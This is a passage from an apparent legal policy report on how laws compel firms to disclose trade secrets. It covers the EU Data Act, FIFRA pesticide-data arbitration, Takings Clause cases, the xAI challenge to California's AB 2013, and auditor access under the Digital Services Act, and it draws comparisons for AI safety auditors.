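2. The holder and the recipient agree on proportionate safeguards, such as a confidentiality agreement or strict controls on who can open the files. A third party, such as the mechanic, gets the secrets only as far as its agreed task strictly requires.
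3. If they can't agree on safeguards, or the recipient fails to apply them, the holder may withhold the secret data or stop supplying it.
4. In exceptional circumstances, the holder may refuse a request for specific data altogether. It must demonstrate that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage in spite of the safeguards.

At the third and fourth stages, the holder must give the recipient written reasons and notify a national authority. These notices let the authority see whether a company is refusing unusually often, even if no recipient complains.

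"Serious economic damage" means a loss that is both serious and irreparable. The holder must support its forecast of damage with objective evidence, such as how confidential the data is, how new and unusual the product is, and whether courts outside the EU would enforce the holder's rights. *Trade secrets and the Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, points out that the holder must prove the harm before it shares any data. A holder that has never documented what its secrets are worth will struggle to prove this.

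The third stage is easier to abuse, because the holder doesn't have to show any damage. A manufacturer could ask a two-person workshop to install a separate secure computer system and pay for a yearly audit, then withhold the data if the workshop didn't agree. The demand would probably be disproportionate, but the workshop would have to complain to establish that, and meanwhile its customer might take the tractor to the manufacturer's own dealer.

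If a recipient misuses the data, the holder can require it to delete its copies and pay compensation. In serious cases the holder can also make it stop selling products based on the data.

The Act overrides secrecy only for its own right of access. Its general chapter on data sharing between businesses also covers duties to share data under other EU laws, but those duties do not extend to trade secrets unless the law says otherwise.

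### Danger as a separate ground

A company may also have security reasons to refuse access. Under Article 4(2), users and data holders can agree by contract to restrict accessing, using or further sharing data, but only if these activities could undermine the product's legal security requirements, with a serious adverse effect on people's health, safety or security. Sector regulators can give technical advice, and a holder that refuses on this ground must notify the national authority.

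Unlike Apple's exception under the Digital Markets Act, this ground protects people, so a manufacturer can't rely on it merely because someone might damage its product. The manufacturer would have a good case if the data helped a hacker disable a car's brakes, and a weaker one if it helped a thief take a parked car, since the victim loses property but may never be in danger.

A holder can also cite cybersecurity when trying to prove serious economic damage. A manufacturer might argue that a leak would force it to recall 200,000 cars. It would still have to show that the leak was highly likely to cause such a loss despite the safeguards, so a remote chance of a disastrous attack might not be enough. This test seems poorly suited to security risks, because the worst outcomes are often unlikely.

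### Paying for the data

The user pays nothing, but the holder can charge a business that receives the data at the user's request. The price must be reasonable and non-discriminatory. It can cover the cost of formatting, storing and sending the data, plus a margin that takes into account what the holder invested in collecting it. Small and medium-sized companies and non-profit research organisations pay no margin, unless they belong to a larger group.

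Suppose a tractor manufacturer spends €50 preparing and sending a season's readings and wants another €30 towards the cost of its sensors. It could ask a large repair chain for €80, but an independent workshop would owe at most €50. The chain might argue that €30 is too much because the farmer already paid for the sensors when buying the tractor, and the Act allows for a smaller margin if the user's own product helped to generate the data. The manufacturer must show how it calculated the price in enough detail for the recipient to check it.

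The price of access starts from the cost of providing it, as in the EU's decision on Google's search data, and the recipient is not paying for the data itself. A manufacturer therefore can't charge more because a secret is valuable, and has to protect the secret's value through the safeguards.

### Who settles a dispute

A recipient can go to court at any time. It can also complain to the national authority, which must decide "without undue delay" whether sharing should start or resume, and on what conditions.

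The third route is a dispute settlement body, which a member state certifies after checking that it is independent, has the necessary expertise and can work quickly and cheaply. The body must decide within 90 days of receiving the request. Member states don't have to set up such bodies themselves. These bodies can handle disputes over price and other terms as well as refusals.

The rules on costs strongly favour recipients. If the holder loses a dispute about a refusal, it pays all the body's fees and the recipient's reasonable expenses. If the holder wins, the recipient does not have to reimburse it unless the recipient clearly acted in bad faith. But both sides must agree to take a refusal to the body, and its decision binds them only if they agreed to that before the proceedings began. A holder with a weak case has little reason to agree to either, so the national authority is probably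 the more useful route for a small company facing a stubborn manufacturer.

Ninety days is shorter than the roughly six months that a developer may spend contesting a refusal by Apple, but it is still a long time for a farmer whose tractor breaks down at harvest. The Act does not provide for temporary access while the body decides.

The procedure also puts real secrets at risk because each side must receive the other's submissions. A manufacturer that explains in detail why a file is sensitive may reveal part of what it wants to protect. The Data Act does not provide for summaries like those in the American search case, though a manufacturer could presumably ask the recipient to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

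### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* proposed changes to several digital laws, including the Data Act. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* describes a new ground for refusing access, which would apply if the holder can demonstrate a high risk that a trade secret will leak to a company from a country with weaker protection than the EU's. The ground would also cover leaks to EU-based companies controlled by a company from such a country.

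Germany, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France were among the governments seeking stronger protection, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Some governments considered the proof of damage too bureaucratic and wanted to end the automatic notice to authorities, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a note of 1 June to national representatives. Cyprus, which was chairing the talks, eased the conditions for refusal but rejected further German proposals because, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), they had arrived very late and many of them would have reopened the substance of the law.

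The resulting draft, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dates from 22 June. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* sets out how it would change the test:

| | Data Act now | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| When a holder may refuse | Only in exceptional circumstances | No such limit |
| Serious economic damage | Must be highly likely | Must be likely |
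| Objective evidence | Factors the holder must address | The same factors, as examples |
| Leak to a country with weaker protection | One factor in judging the damage | A separate ground, with no need to show damage |

In comments circulated in the Council of the EU, Czechia objected that the draft would make the exceptions widely applicable and undermine the law's main principles. It said the Netherlands, Belgium, Malta and Greece also preferred an earlier version.

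Czechia has a good case, especially against the new ground. Holders can already cite poor enforcement abroad as evidence of likely damage, so the change mainly helps holders that can't show damage is likely. It could also affect ordinary European businesses. If a foreign investor bought a German repair chain, a manufacturer might refuse to give the chain data that it still supplied to the chain's competitors, even if the data never left Germany. The draft tries to limit this by requiring holders to judge each case separately instead of rejecting everyone from a given country, and the Commission would issue guidelines. But holders would not need to fully analyse the other country's law, and many of them compete with the companies they would be judging.

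The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament should settle its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* says one aim is to ensure that nobody discloses a secret before both sides have adopted the necessary safeguards, which the Data Act already requires. In Parliament, two committees published a joint draft in June that would add oversight provisions to the Act, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). EU leaders hope to finish all the simplification laws by the end of 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook*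 (2026). Until the two institutions agree, the stricter 2023 test applies.

### Repair information for cars

Drivers have the same rights under the Data Act as any other user, but a mechanic often needs information that driving a car does not generate, such as instructions for replacing a lock. A separate EU law, Regulation 2018/858, requires car manufacturers to give independent repairers access to repair information and has its own rule on fees.

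Some repair information would also help a thief, so the SERMI scheme accredits independent repairers before they receive theft-relevant data. Under the Data Act, by contrast, a manufacturer and a garage have to agree on safeguards for the particular secrets involved. Because accreditation assesses the garage itself, one check can cover many repairs, and the garage does not have to negotiate over its trustworthiness with a manufacturer whose dealers compete with it.

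Accreditation can't stop an honest garage from being hacked, and it does little to protect commercial secrets, because a repairer with no interest in stealing cars might still pass a valuable document to a parts maker. Manufacturers also have security concerns besides theft. Case C-296/22 at the Court of Justice concerned conditions that a manufacturer had justified on cybersecurity grounds.

### One request under both regimes

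Suppose a car will not start, and its owner asks the manufacturer to send a small garage the log from the immobiliser, the device that keeps the engine from starting unless it recognises the key. The log consists of codes, so the garage also asks for the specification that explains them. A competitor could use the specification to copy the design, and a thief could use it to learn how to imitate a key.

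The log is data from the use of the car, so the Data Act covers it. The specification is harder to classify. The holder must supply the metadata necessary to interpret the data, which would include the meaning of the log's codes. But the manufacturer could reasonably argue that the rest of the specification describes how the immobiliser works and is not metadata. If the garage needs the rest for the repair, it would have to rely on the vehicle rules.

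| Rule | What the manufacturer may demand |
|---|---|
| Data Act: safeguards | A confidentiality agreement, named staff, or viewing on a secure system; disclosure of only what the repair requires |
| Data Act: refusal | To keep specific data back, if it proves that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the safeguards |
| Data Act: security | A contract term restricting access, if the data could undermine legal security requirements and seriously endanger people |
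| Data Act: price | The cost of supplying the data, with no margin because the garage is small |
| Vehicle repair rules | SERMI accreditation before it hands over theft-relevant data, and a fee within the regulation's rule |

The manufacturer would find it hard to refuse access outright under the Data Act. The risk of copying is commercial, and a confidentiality agreement with a small garage would largely address it. The risk of theft is more serious, but it falls mainly on car owners. It therefore counts only indirectly as economic damage to the manufacturer, and it may not endanger anyone's safety.

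The manufacturer could more simply translate the codes itself and send the garage a readable log. The garage could then diagnose the fault without seeing the specification. If the car turned out to need a new key, the garage would have to ask for theft-relevant information, and the manufacturer could then require accreditation.

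## Pesticide safety data: compulsory licensing, arbitration and the Takings Clause

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers a pesticide only after seeing tests of its effects on health and the environment. Pesticide manufacturers therefore have less room to withhold information than car manufacturers, who can often tell a garage what a fault code means without explaining how the part works. Because the confidential information is itself safety test data, pesticide law is one of the closest older parallels to rules on AI safety evaluation.

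The tests are expensive. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on them when it challenged the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), according to the Supreme Court's 1984 opinion. A second company that wanted to sell the same chemical after the patent expired could repeat all the tests, but that would waste money and the EPA would learn little. FIFRA lets the second company rely on the first company's tests if it pays for them.

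### Relying on a competitor's tests

Congress first tried this in 1972, but it exempted trade secrets. Companies claimed that their health and safety data qualified, courts agreed, and new registrations "ground to a virtual halt", according to a Senate report quoted in the Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1985). In 1978 Congress ended the exemption for health, safety and environmental data and set new terms:

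- For ten years after the EPA registers a pesticide with a new active ingredient, no other applicant may rely on the data without the first company's permission.
- From then until 15 years after the first company submitted the data, another applicant may rely on them if it offers to pay.
- After that, anyone may rely on them for nothing.

Suppose a company submits its tests in January 1980 and the EPA registers the product in January 1982. The company has exclusive use of the data until January 1992. From then until January 1995, competitors can rely on the data if they offer to pay. For data that never qualified for exclusive use, such as tests submitted in the mid-1970s, competitors must offer to pay throughout the 15 years after submission.

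The later applicant can cite the tests without reading them, and the EPA, which already has them on file, considers them again. The applicant therefore gets much of their commercial benefit without learning what they contain. No competitor of Microsoft or Google could have used protocols or search data this way.

The applicant must send the first company an offer and give the EPA proof of delivery. If the two companies do not agree within 90 days on a price or a way to set one, either can ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a government agency, to appoint an arbitrator. The companies split the arbitrator's fee equally. The arbitrator's decision is final unless someone can show fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. An applicant that refuses to take part or to pay loses its registration, and a first company that refuses to take part loses its compensation. Courts can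 also enforce the awards, according to ELR's *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002), a summary of one such case.

The EPA may not delay a registration while the price is in dispute, so the company that first submitted the data cannot keep a competitor out by haggling, as Google might under the European decision on search data. But the competitor takes a risk, because it may not know what the data will cost until after citing them. *Think Before You Cite*, by the law firm Taft, warns clients that this can be an expensive mistake.

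Similar rules apply when a company adds a new use to a registered product or when the EPA reviews an existing one, according to the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021). They do not apply to emergency exemptions or experimental permits.

### The price of a five-year head start

FIFRA does not specify how arbitrators should calculate the payment. The EPA tried to devise a formula in the 1970s and gave up. The head of its pesticides office told Congress, "We frankly don't know how to do it." In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co.* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted his testimony to explain why Congress left the matter to arbitrators. In 1978 Congress also deleted the words that had promised "reasonable compensation for producing the test data".

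That lawsuit arose from the first award under the 1978 rules. Stauffer had invented butylate, a weedkiller for corn, and its patent expired in 1976. PPG then registered its own butylate by relying on Stauffer's tests, which let it start selling about five years sooner. In 1983 the arbitrators ordered PPG to pay half the cost of the tests, plus an inflation-adjusted 15 cents on every pound it sold over ten years.

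*Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, a 1986 note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, gives the figures behind the award. The arbitrators expected PPG to sell about 47 million pounds in the first five years. In the table, sales over the next five years are assumed to be the same, and the market share in the second row is hypothetical.

| Method | Calculation | PPG would owe |
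|---|---|---|
| Equal split of test costs | Half of $2.93 million | $1.465 million |
| Split by market share, if PPG had 20% | 20% of $2.93 million | $586,000 |
| Equal split plus early entry (the actual award) | $1.465 million, plus 15 cents on 94.5 million pounds | About $15.6 million before inflation |

Including the value of early entry made the price more than ten times as high, and more than five times the cost of the tests. Stauffer still complained that it had received about $50 million too little.

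The Columbia note argues that Congress meant companies to share only the cost of testing. It cites Senator Patrick Leahy, who said the scheme would let the first company recover its costs while guaranteeing small companies a way into the market. The Justice Department had warned in 1977 that high payments could in effect extend expired patents. By the note's account, the arbitrators valued PPG's early entry at about $14 million, roughly what the royalty would cost, so PPG would have kept little of the benefit Congress wanted to give new competitors.

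The district court rejected PPG's argument that the arbitrators could count only costs. It was right on the wording of the law, because Congress had deleted the phrase that supported PPG. The concern about small companies is also fairly weak, because a royalty on sales grows with the business. A company selling 500,000 pounds a year would have paid $750,000 over ten years for early entry, but $1.465 million as an equal share of the test costs. Cost sharing, which the note prefers, could therefore be the bigger obstacle for that company.

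The award fits badly with the idea of RAND pricing that the European Commission applied to Microsoft, which excluded the value from Microsoft's market power. Much of what PPG paid for was relief from a delay that regulation had created.

### Arbitrators in place of judges

Thirteen chemical companies, including Stauffer, argued that only a federal judge could settle these disputes, because Article III of the Constitution gives the judicial power to judges with life tenure, which private arbitrators lack. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against the companies. The Court reasoned that their right to payment came from FIFRA and not from state contract or property law, so Congress had more freedom to decide how to enforce it. The companies had also joined the registration scheme voluntarily, and the courts could still deal with fraud or misconduct by an arbitrator.

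The Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress could let arbitrators set the price without giving them a standard to follow. The district court in PPG's case held that Congress could, partly because the arbitrators had no stake in the pesticide industry.

Congress could presumably use arbitration in the same way for disputes over an auditor's access to an AI company, if it created that right of access itself. A claim that an auditor had leaked a trade secret would be a harder case, because it would look more like the ordinary lawsuits that the Supreme Court distinguished from FIFRA claims.

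### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Monsanto argued that the EPA would take its property by using its data for competitors or releasing it to the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the clause. It then considered whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the EPA would keep its data secret. When a regulation reduces the value of property, courts normally weigh three factors: the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, the economic impact, and the character of the government's action.

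The answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What FIFRA provided | Is use or disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | It was silent on disclosing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not disclose designated trade secrets, or use them for another applicant without consent | Yes, if compensation falls short |
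| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could release safety data and use them for others on stated terms | No |

Monsanto kept a protected interest in the data it submitted only if the government had agreed to keep the data confidential. The law contained that agreement between 1972 and 1978. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and submitted data anyway, in exchange for permission to sell its products.

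For the years before 1972, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal staff to leak trade secrets. The majority replied that the Act was not a promise of confidentiality, and that a company in such a heavily regulated industry should have expected the government to consider disclosure one day. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, by contrast, thought publishing the data from those years would be a taking. She had a good point, because the majority itself accepted that no law before 1972 had authorised the EPA to disclose Monsanto's data, which gave the company some reason to rely on the government's silence.

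Monsanto also objected that the real beneficiaries were its competitors, so any taking was not for public use. The justices answered that Congress could serve the public by avoiding duplicate research and increasing competition.

Monsanto could not stop the EPA from using or disclosing data from the protected years, even though the government had promised to keep it secret. It could only seek compensation, first from the competitor through arbitration and then by suing the federal government for any shortfall.

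### Open to the public, closed to foreign competitors

Since 1978 FIFRA has let qualified members of the public see health, safety and environmental data even when the data are trade secrets. But the EPA may not release information that would reveal a company's manufacturing or quality control processes, or certain details about added inert ingredients, unless it has decided that disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

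The trial judge in Monsanto's case saw no use in public access to the safety data, because the EPA had already checked that each product was safe. The Supreme Court disagreed because disclosure also lets the public check the EPA's decisions. The same reasoning applies to an AI auditor, whose conclusions are easier to trust when outsiders can see some of the evidence.

The EPA may not give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the company that submitted them consents. This is probably because a competitor might use the tests to register a product abroad, where FIFRA gives the submitting company no right to payment. A competitor inside the United States gains little from reading the tests, since it must still pay to rely on them at the EPA. FIFRA also makes it a crime for government employees and contractors to disclose confidential data wrongfully.

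The division between safety results and manufacturing methods would be harder to apply to AI. A toxicity study can show that a chemical harms fish without explaining how to make it cheaply, but an AI test transcript may contain both evidence of danger and reasoning that rivals would want to copy.

### The tobacco ingredients that stayed secret

Massachusetts passed a law in 1996 requiring tobacco companies to list every additive in each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and if its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston (the First Circuit) upheld an order blocking the law.

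The lists were valuable. The companies had tried to copy each other's products by chemical analysis and failed, but an ordered list of ingredients would have made copying much easier. Some of the brands were worth billions of dollars.

Judge Juan Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, distinguished Monsanto's case mainly by timing. Monsanto had already submitted its data when it objected to how the EPA would use them, whereas the tobacco companies sued before handing anything over and so had not accepted the state's terms. Torruella also thought the companies could reasonably expect secrecy, because Massachusetts had protected trade secrets for more than a century and no other government published complete ingredient lists for each brand. He thought a state could not remove that expectation simply by passing a law.

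The argument about timing is not wholly convincing, because the Supreme Court's ruling covered all data submitted after September 1978, including data Monsanto had not yet produced. The two laws differed more clearly in what companies received. FIFRA gave Monsanto a registration, a period of exclusive use and a right to payment from competitors. Massachusetts only let companies keep selling products already on the market. A company that objected to publication could reformulate its product or withdraw it from the state.

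Massachusetts had also asked for more than it seemed to need. Torruella suggested that the state could have told smokers about only the ingredients that posed a health risk. Minnesota required companies to report only a few substances, such as ammonia and lead. Texas required full lists for each brand but did not let officials publish trade secrets, and the tobacco companies had complied without challenging that law.

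The ruling is a weak precedent for anything broader. The three judges split three ways and gave the companies an injunction, although the Takings Clause provides only for compensation, as Holland & Knight (2004) pointed out. Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but read the Monsanto decision differently.

### Raisins and food stamps

Two later Supreme Court decisions changed the surrounding law. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a rule that made raisin growers give part of their crop to the government in some years. The Court held that seizing personal property is a taking, just as seizing land is, and that the growers had not agreed to the seizure by choosing to sell raisins. It said Monsanto had given up data in exchange for a valuable benefit, a permit to sell dangerous chemicals, whereas selling raisins was not such a benefit.

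*Horne* therefore makes it harder for a government to argue that a company accepted disclosure merely by staying in business. This matters for AI because developers do not need a product licence to release a model in California. A state that required one could argue that developers accepted disclosure in exchange for the licence, but it would still have to show that releasing an AI model is more like selling pesticides than selling raisins.

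In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had requested data on how much individual shops received in food stamps under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. Lower courts had let agencies withhold such business information only if disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement. An agency can now withhold business information that the owner normally and actually keeps private, at least if the government has given an assurance of privacy.

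This gave companies' confidential reports to federal agencies more protection from disclosure, including to journalists. It did not limit Congress's power to order publication, and it does not apply to state records laws.

### Drug prices in Oregon

The most important recent ruling on compelled disclosure came from the federal appeals court for the western states and concerned a 2018 Oregon law. The law requires drug manufacturers to explain certain price increases of 10% or more and to report costs, revenue and profits. The state publishes the information but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. Companies had made more than 10,500 trade-secret claims by the end of 2023, according to their trade association, PhRMA, and the state had published none of the information those claims covered.

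In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), PhRMA argued that any use of the public-interest exception would be a taking. All three Ninth Circuit judges rejected this challenge. The majority applied the three-factor test instead of treating publication like a physical seizure, and found that the test did not support PhRMA's challenge. Judge Carlos Bea added that Oregon's trade-secret law had long included a public-interest exception, so companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy.

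The judges disagreed about free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The majority classed the reports as commercial speech because they contain economic information about products on sale. A law compelling such speech has to pass at most "intermediate scrutiny", meaning that it must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. The majority held that Oregon's law met this test. Bea thought that making a company explain its pricing strategy went beyond commercial speech and was unconstitutional.

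The full court declined to rehear the case in October 2025, and PhRMA (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court.

### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI to provide a high-level summary of their training data, covering its sources and types, any copyrighted material or personal information in it, how they processed it, and their use of synthetic data, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. xAI sued three days before the law took effect and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

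The company argues that the law is unconstitutional because it compels speech, is too vague, and would take the company's trade secrets without compensation by requiring their publication. On takings, it argues that a model's performance depends heavily on the quality and uniqueness of its data, so developers spend a great deal on finding good sources (Goodwin, *xAI Challenges California's Training Data*, 2026).

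Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and could sue, but he found its takings claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI had not shown which information the summary would reveal or why it was a trade secret. AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* reports that he thought the law would probably pass intermediate scrutiny on free speech. His ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still prove its case with better evidence.

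The company may struggle to find it. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty. A summary can say that a developer paid to license news archives and leave out the publishers' names and the filtering method. The Massachusetts law, by contrast, required lists detailed enough to help a competitor copy a cigarette.

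xAI has a better argument about older models. AB 2013 also covers systems that developers released before California passed it in September 2024, so they could not have known that they would have to describe the data. In Monsanto's case the lack of a promise defeated a similar complaint about data from before 1972, but Monsanto had at least chosen to give that data to the government.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of its position and cited their court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosures, as reported by Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

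The Oregon ruling helps California more on speech than on takings, because Oregon had a procedure for keeping trade secrets confidential and had never overridden that protection. AB 2013 instead requires developers to publish the summary.

### Disclosure to an auditor bound by confidentiality

A law that gives an auditor confidential access would be easier to defend than AB 2013. The auditor's duty of confidentiality would preserve the AI company's trade secrets, so access alone would do little economic damage. The Texas tobacco law, which also provides for confidential disclosure, is a useful comparison, although no court tested it.

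It should not matter much that the auditor is a private organisation, because the Supreme Court found a public use in FIFRA even though the direct beneficiaries were competing companies. If a secret leaked, the company could sue the auditor. The state would risk liability mainly if it had ordered its publication or required access without adequate safeguards.

Free-speech objections should also be weaker when a law only requires a company to hand over existing records. A law requiring a company to explain publicly why its model is safe enough would be more vulnerable, at least before a judge who shared Bea's view of Oregon's law. But the Ninth Circuit's majority upheld Oregon's requirement to explain price increases, so a requirement to explain safety could survive too.

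Publication would need more care. A report limited to conclusions, with a rule allowing redactions, would carry little risk. A state that published the transcripts could face the same objections Massachusetts did, especially if a summary would inform the public nearly as well.

Legislators also need to decide early what they may later want to publish. Suppose a state promises in 2027 to keep everything an auditor collects secret, then changes the law in 2029 after a serious accident. Under *Monsanto*, the state could probably set new terms for data it collected after the change, but publishing trade secrets it collected before then could require compensation. If the 2027 law had allowed publication in an emergency, the state would not be breaking a promise, though companies could challenge the law before they handed over any data.

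## Auditors and researchers inside large platforms: the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, already gives private auditors confidential access to technology companies. It governs how online services handle illegal content, advertising and risks to their users. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, which reach at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, each month. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group, classing it as a search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

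Outsiders can see these companies' confidential information in two ways. Under Article 37, each company hires an auditor every year to check whether it obeys the Act. Under Article 40, a national regulator vets academic researchers and orders the company to give them data.

### What the auditor may see

The text of the Digital Services Act published by the Council of the EU requires a platform to give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises and to answer the auditor's questions. Article 37 has no exception for trade secrets. The auditor must keep what it learns confidential, even after the audit ends, but this duty must not hamper the audit or the Act's rules on transparency and enforcement. A platform therefore cannot withhold a file from its auditor on grounds of secrecy, though it can cite secrecy to limit what the auditor publishes.

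*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the platform, before the audit starts, to describe its internal controls, explain its algorithms and hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It lets the auditor then ask for personal data, interview engineers, use test environments and obtain records from contractors, such as firms that moderate content. It also bars the platform from using the contract to steer the auditor's methods.

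The auditor has to reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, about whether the platform complied with each duty. It must examine the platform's controls and the evidence of compliance for itself, and test the algorithms if it has reasonable doubts. But it bases its criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If a platform sets a target of answering complaints within a week and meets it, an auditor who thinks a week is a little slow can conclude "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance.

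The auditor also has to be independent:

- It may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit.
- It may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The platform itself checks these conditions before choosing an auditor, and no regulator licenses or appoints auditors. The rules also do not address an auditor's wish to be hired again the following year, a problem US lawmakers also face in writing rules for AI auditors.

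If the platform and the auditor disagree about access, they follow a dispute procedure in their contract, which the auditor must attach to its report. The auditor can't order the platform to open a file, so it can only explain in the report what it was unable to audit and why, and leave the Commission to act.

### What the public may read

The platform must send the audit report to the Commission and its national regulator, and publish it within three months of receiving it. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month to adopt a second report on how it will carry out the recommendations. It may reject a recommendation but must give its reasons.

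Article 42 lets the platform cut confidential information from the public versions, along with anything that could expose security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. Google (2025), for example, published what it labels a "Non-Confidential Version" of the audit of its Play store. Regulators receive the full text and a statement of the reasons for the cuts, but the public has no right to that statement. The Act also gives the auditor no say in the cuts, whereas METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings about Anthropic depended on redacted material.

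Auditors check whether platforms follow the redaction rule, and in the 2025 round they reached a fully positive conclusion for 95% of services, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). This may be because platforms redact sparingly, or because auditors are reluctant to question a client's judgement of what is confidential.

### Two rounds of results

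In the first reports, which came out in late 2024, auditors assessed 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits. X chose FTI Consulting. Among other social media companies, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

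KPMG, which has an interest as one of the auditors, compared the first two rounds.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Negative opinion overall | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

*From regulation to reality*, an earlier article by KPMG staff in Compact, counted 18 of the 19 first-round reports as adverse or qualified, apparently using a wider category.

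The overall opinions look much worse than the conclusions on single duties because one failure makes an opinion negative. A platform that breaks one rule out of a hundred gets the same grade as one that breaks fifty, so readers learn very little from the overall grade. The figures for single duties can also mislead. Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025, but its auditor graded whole articles of the Act, and KPMG counted each grade once for every duty in the article.

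Auditors were toughest on the Act's precise duties. In 2025 they found that 43% of services failed a duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to contest the decision. Only 9% failed the duty to reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or elections, while 43% passed it with comments. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that in the first round most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, but seldom whether its assessment was right.

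#### Conclusions that auditors withheld

The auditors gave no conclusion on some duties, because they lacked evidence or because the Commission was already investigating. Zalando's auditor cited insufficient evidence. FTI could not confirm that X had kept the supporting documents for its risk assessment. X also told FTI about a separate assessment of data-related risks but never provided it.

The more troubling reason for withholding judgement is an open investigation. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised auditors to withhold judgement in many cases where the Commission was investigating the same duty, because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok did this for systemic risks. Albert suspects that they also feared being sued or disciplined if the Commission later disagreed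 with them, and cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel's doubts that the Act permits the practice.

The official justification is weak. An auditor rarely has all the evidence, and it could give a conclusion based on what it had seen and add that the Commission might know more. Withholding judgement leaves the audit without a conclusion in the cases where the Commission has already seen signs of trouble.

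FTI ignored the advice and found that X had failed to assess and reduce its risks properly. For example, X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. X treated this purely as a safeguard and did not consider whether it also created risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

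KPMG found that BDO reached no negative conclusion on any single duty but still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of EU investigations. Comparing these opinions therefore reveals more about the auditors' habits than about the three services.

### How a researcher gets confidential data

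*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to get data. They apply directly to the platform for data already visible on the service, such as public posts. For data held inside the company, they need approval from the regulator in the EU country where the platform is established.

To be approved, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. A non-profit that is not a research organisation can ask only for the public data.

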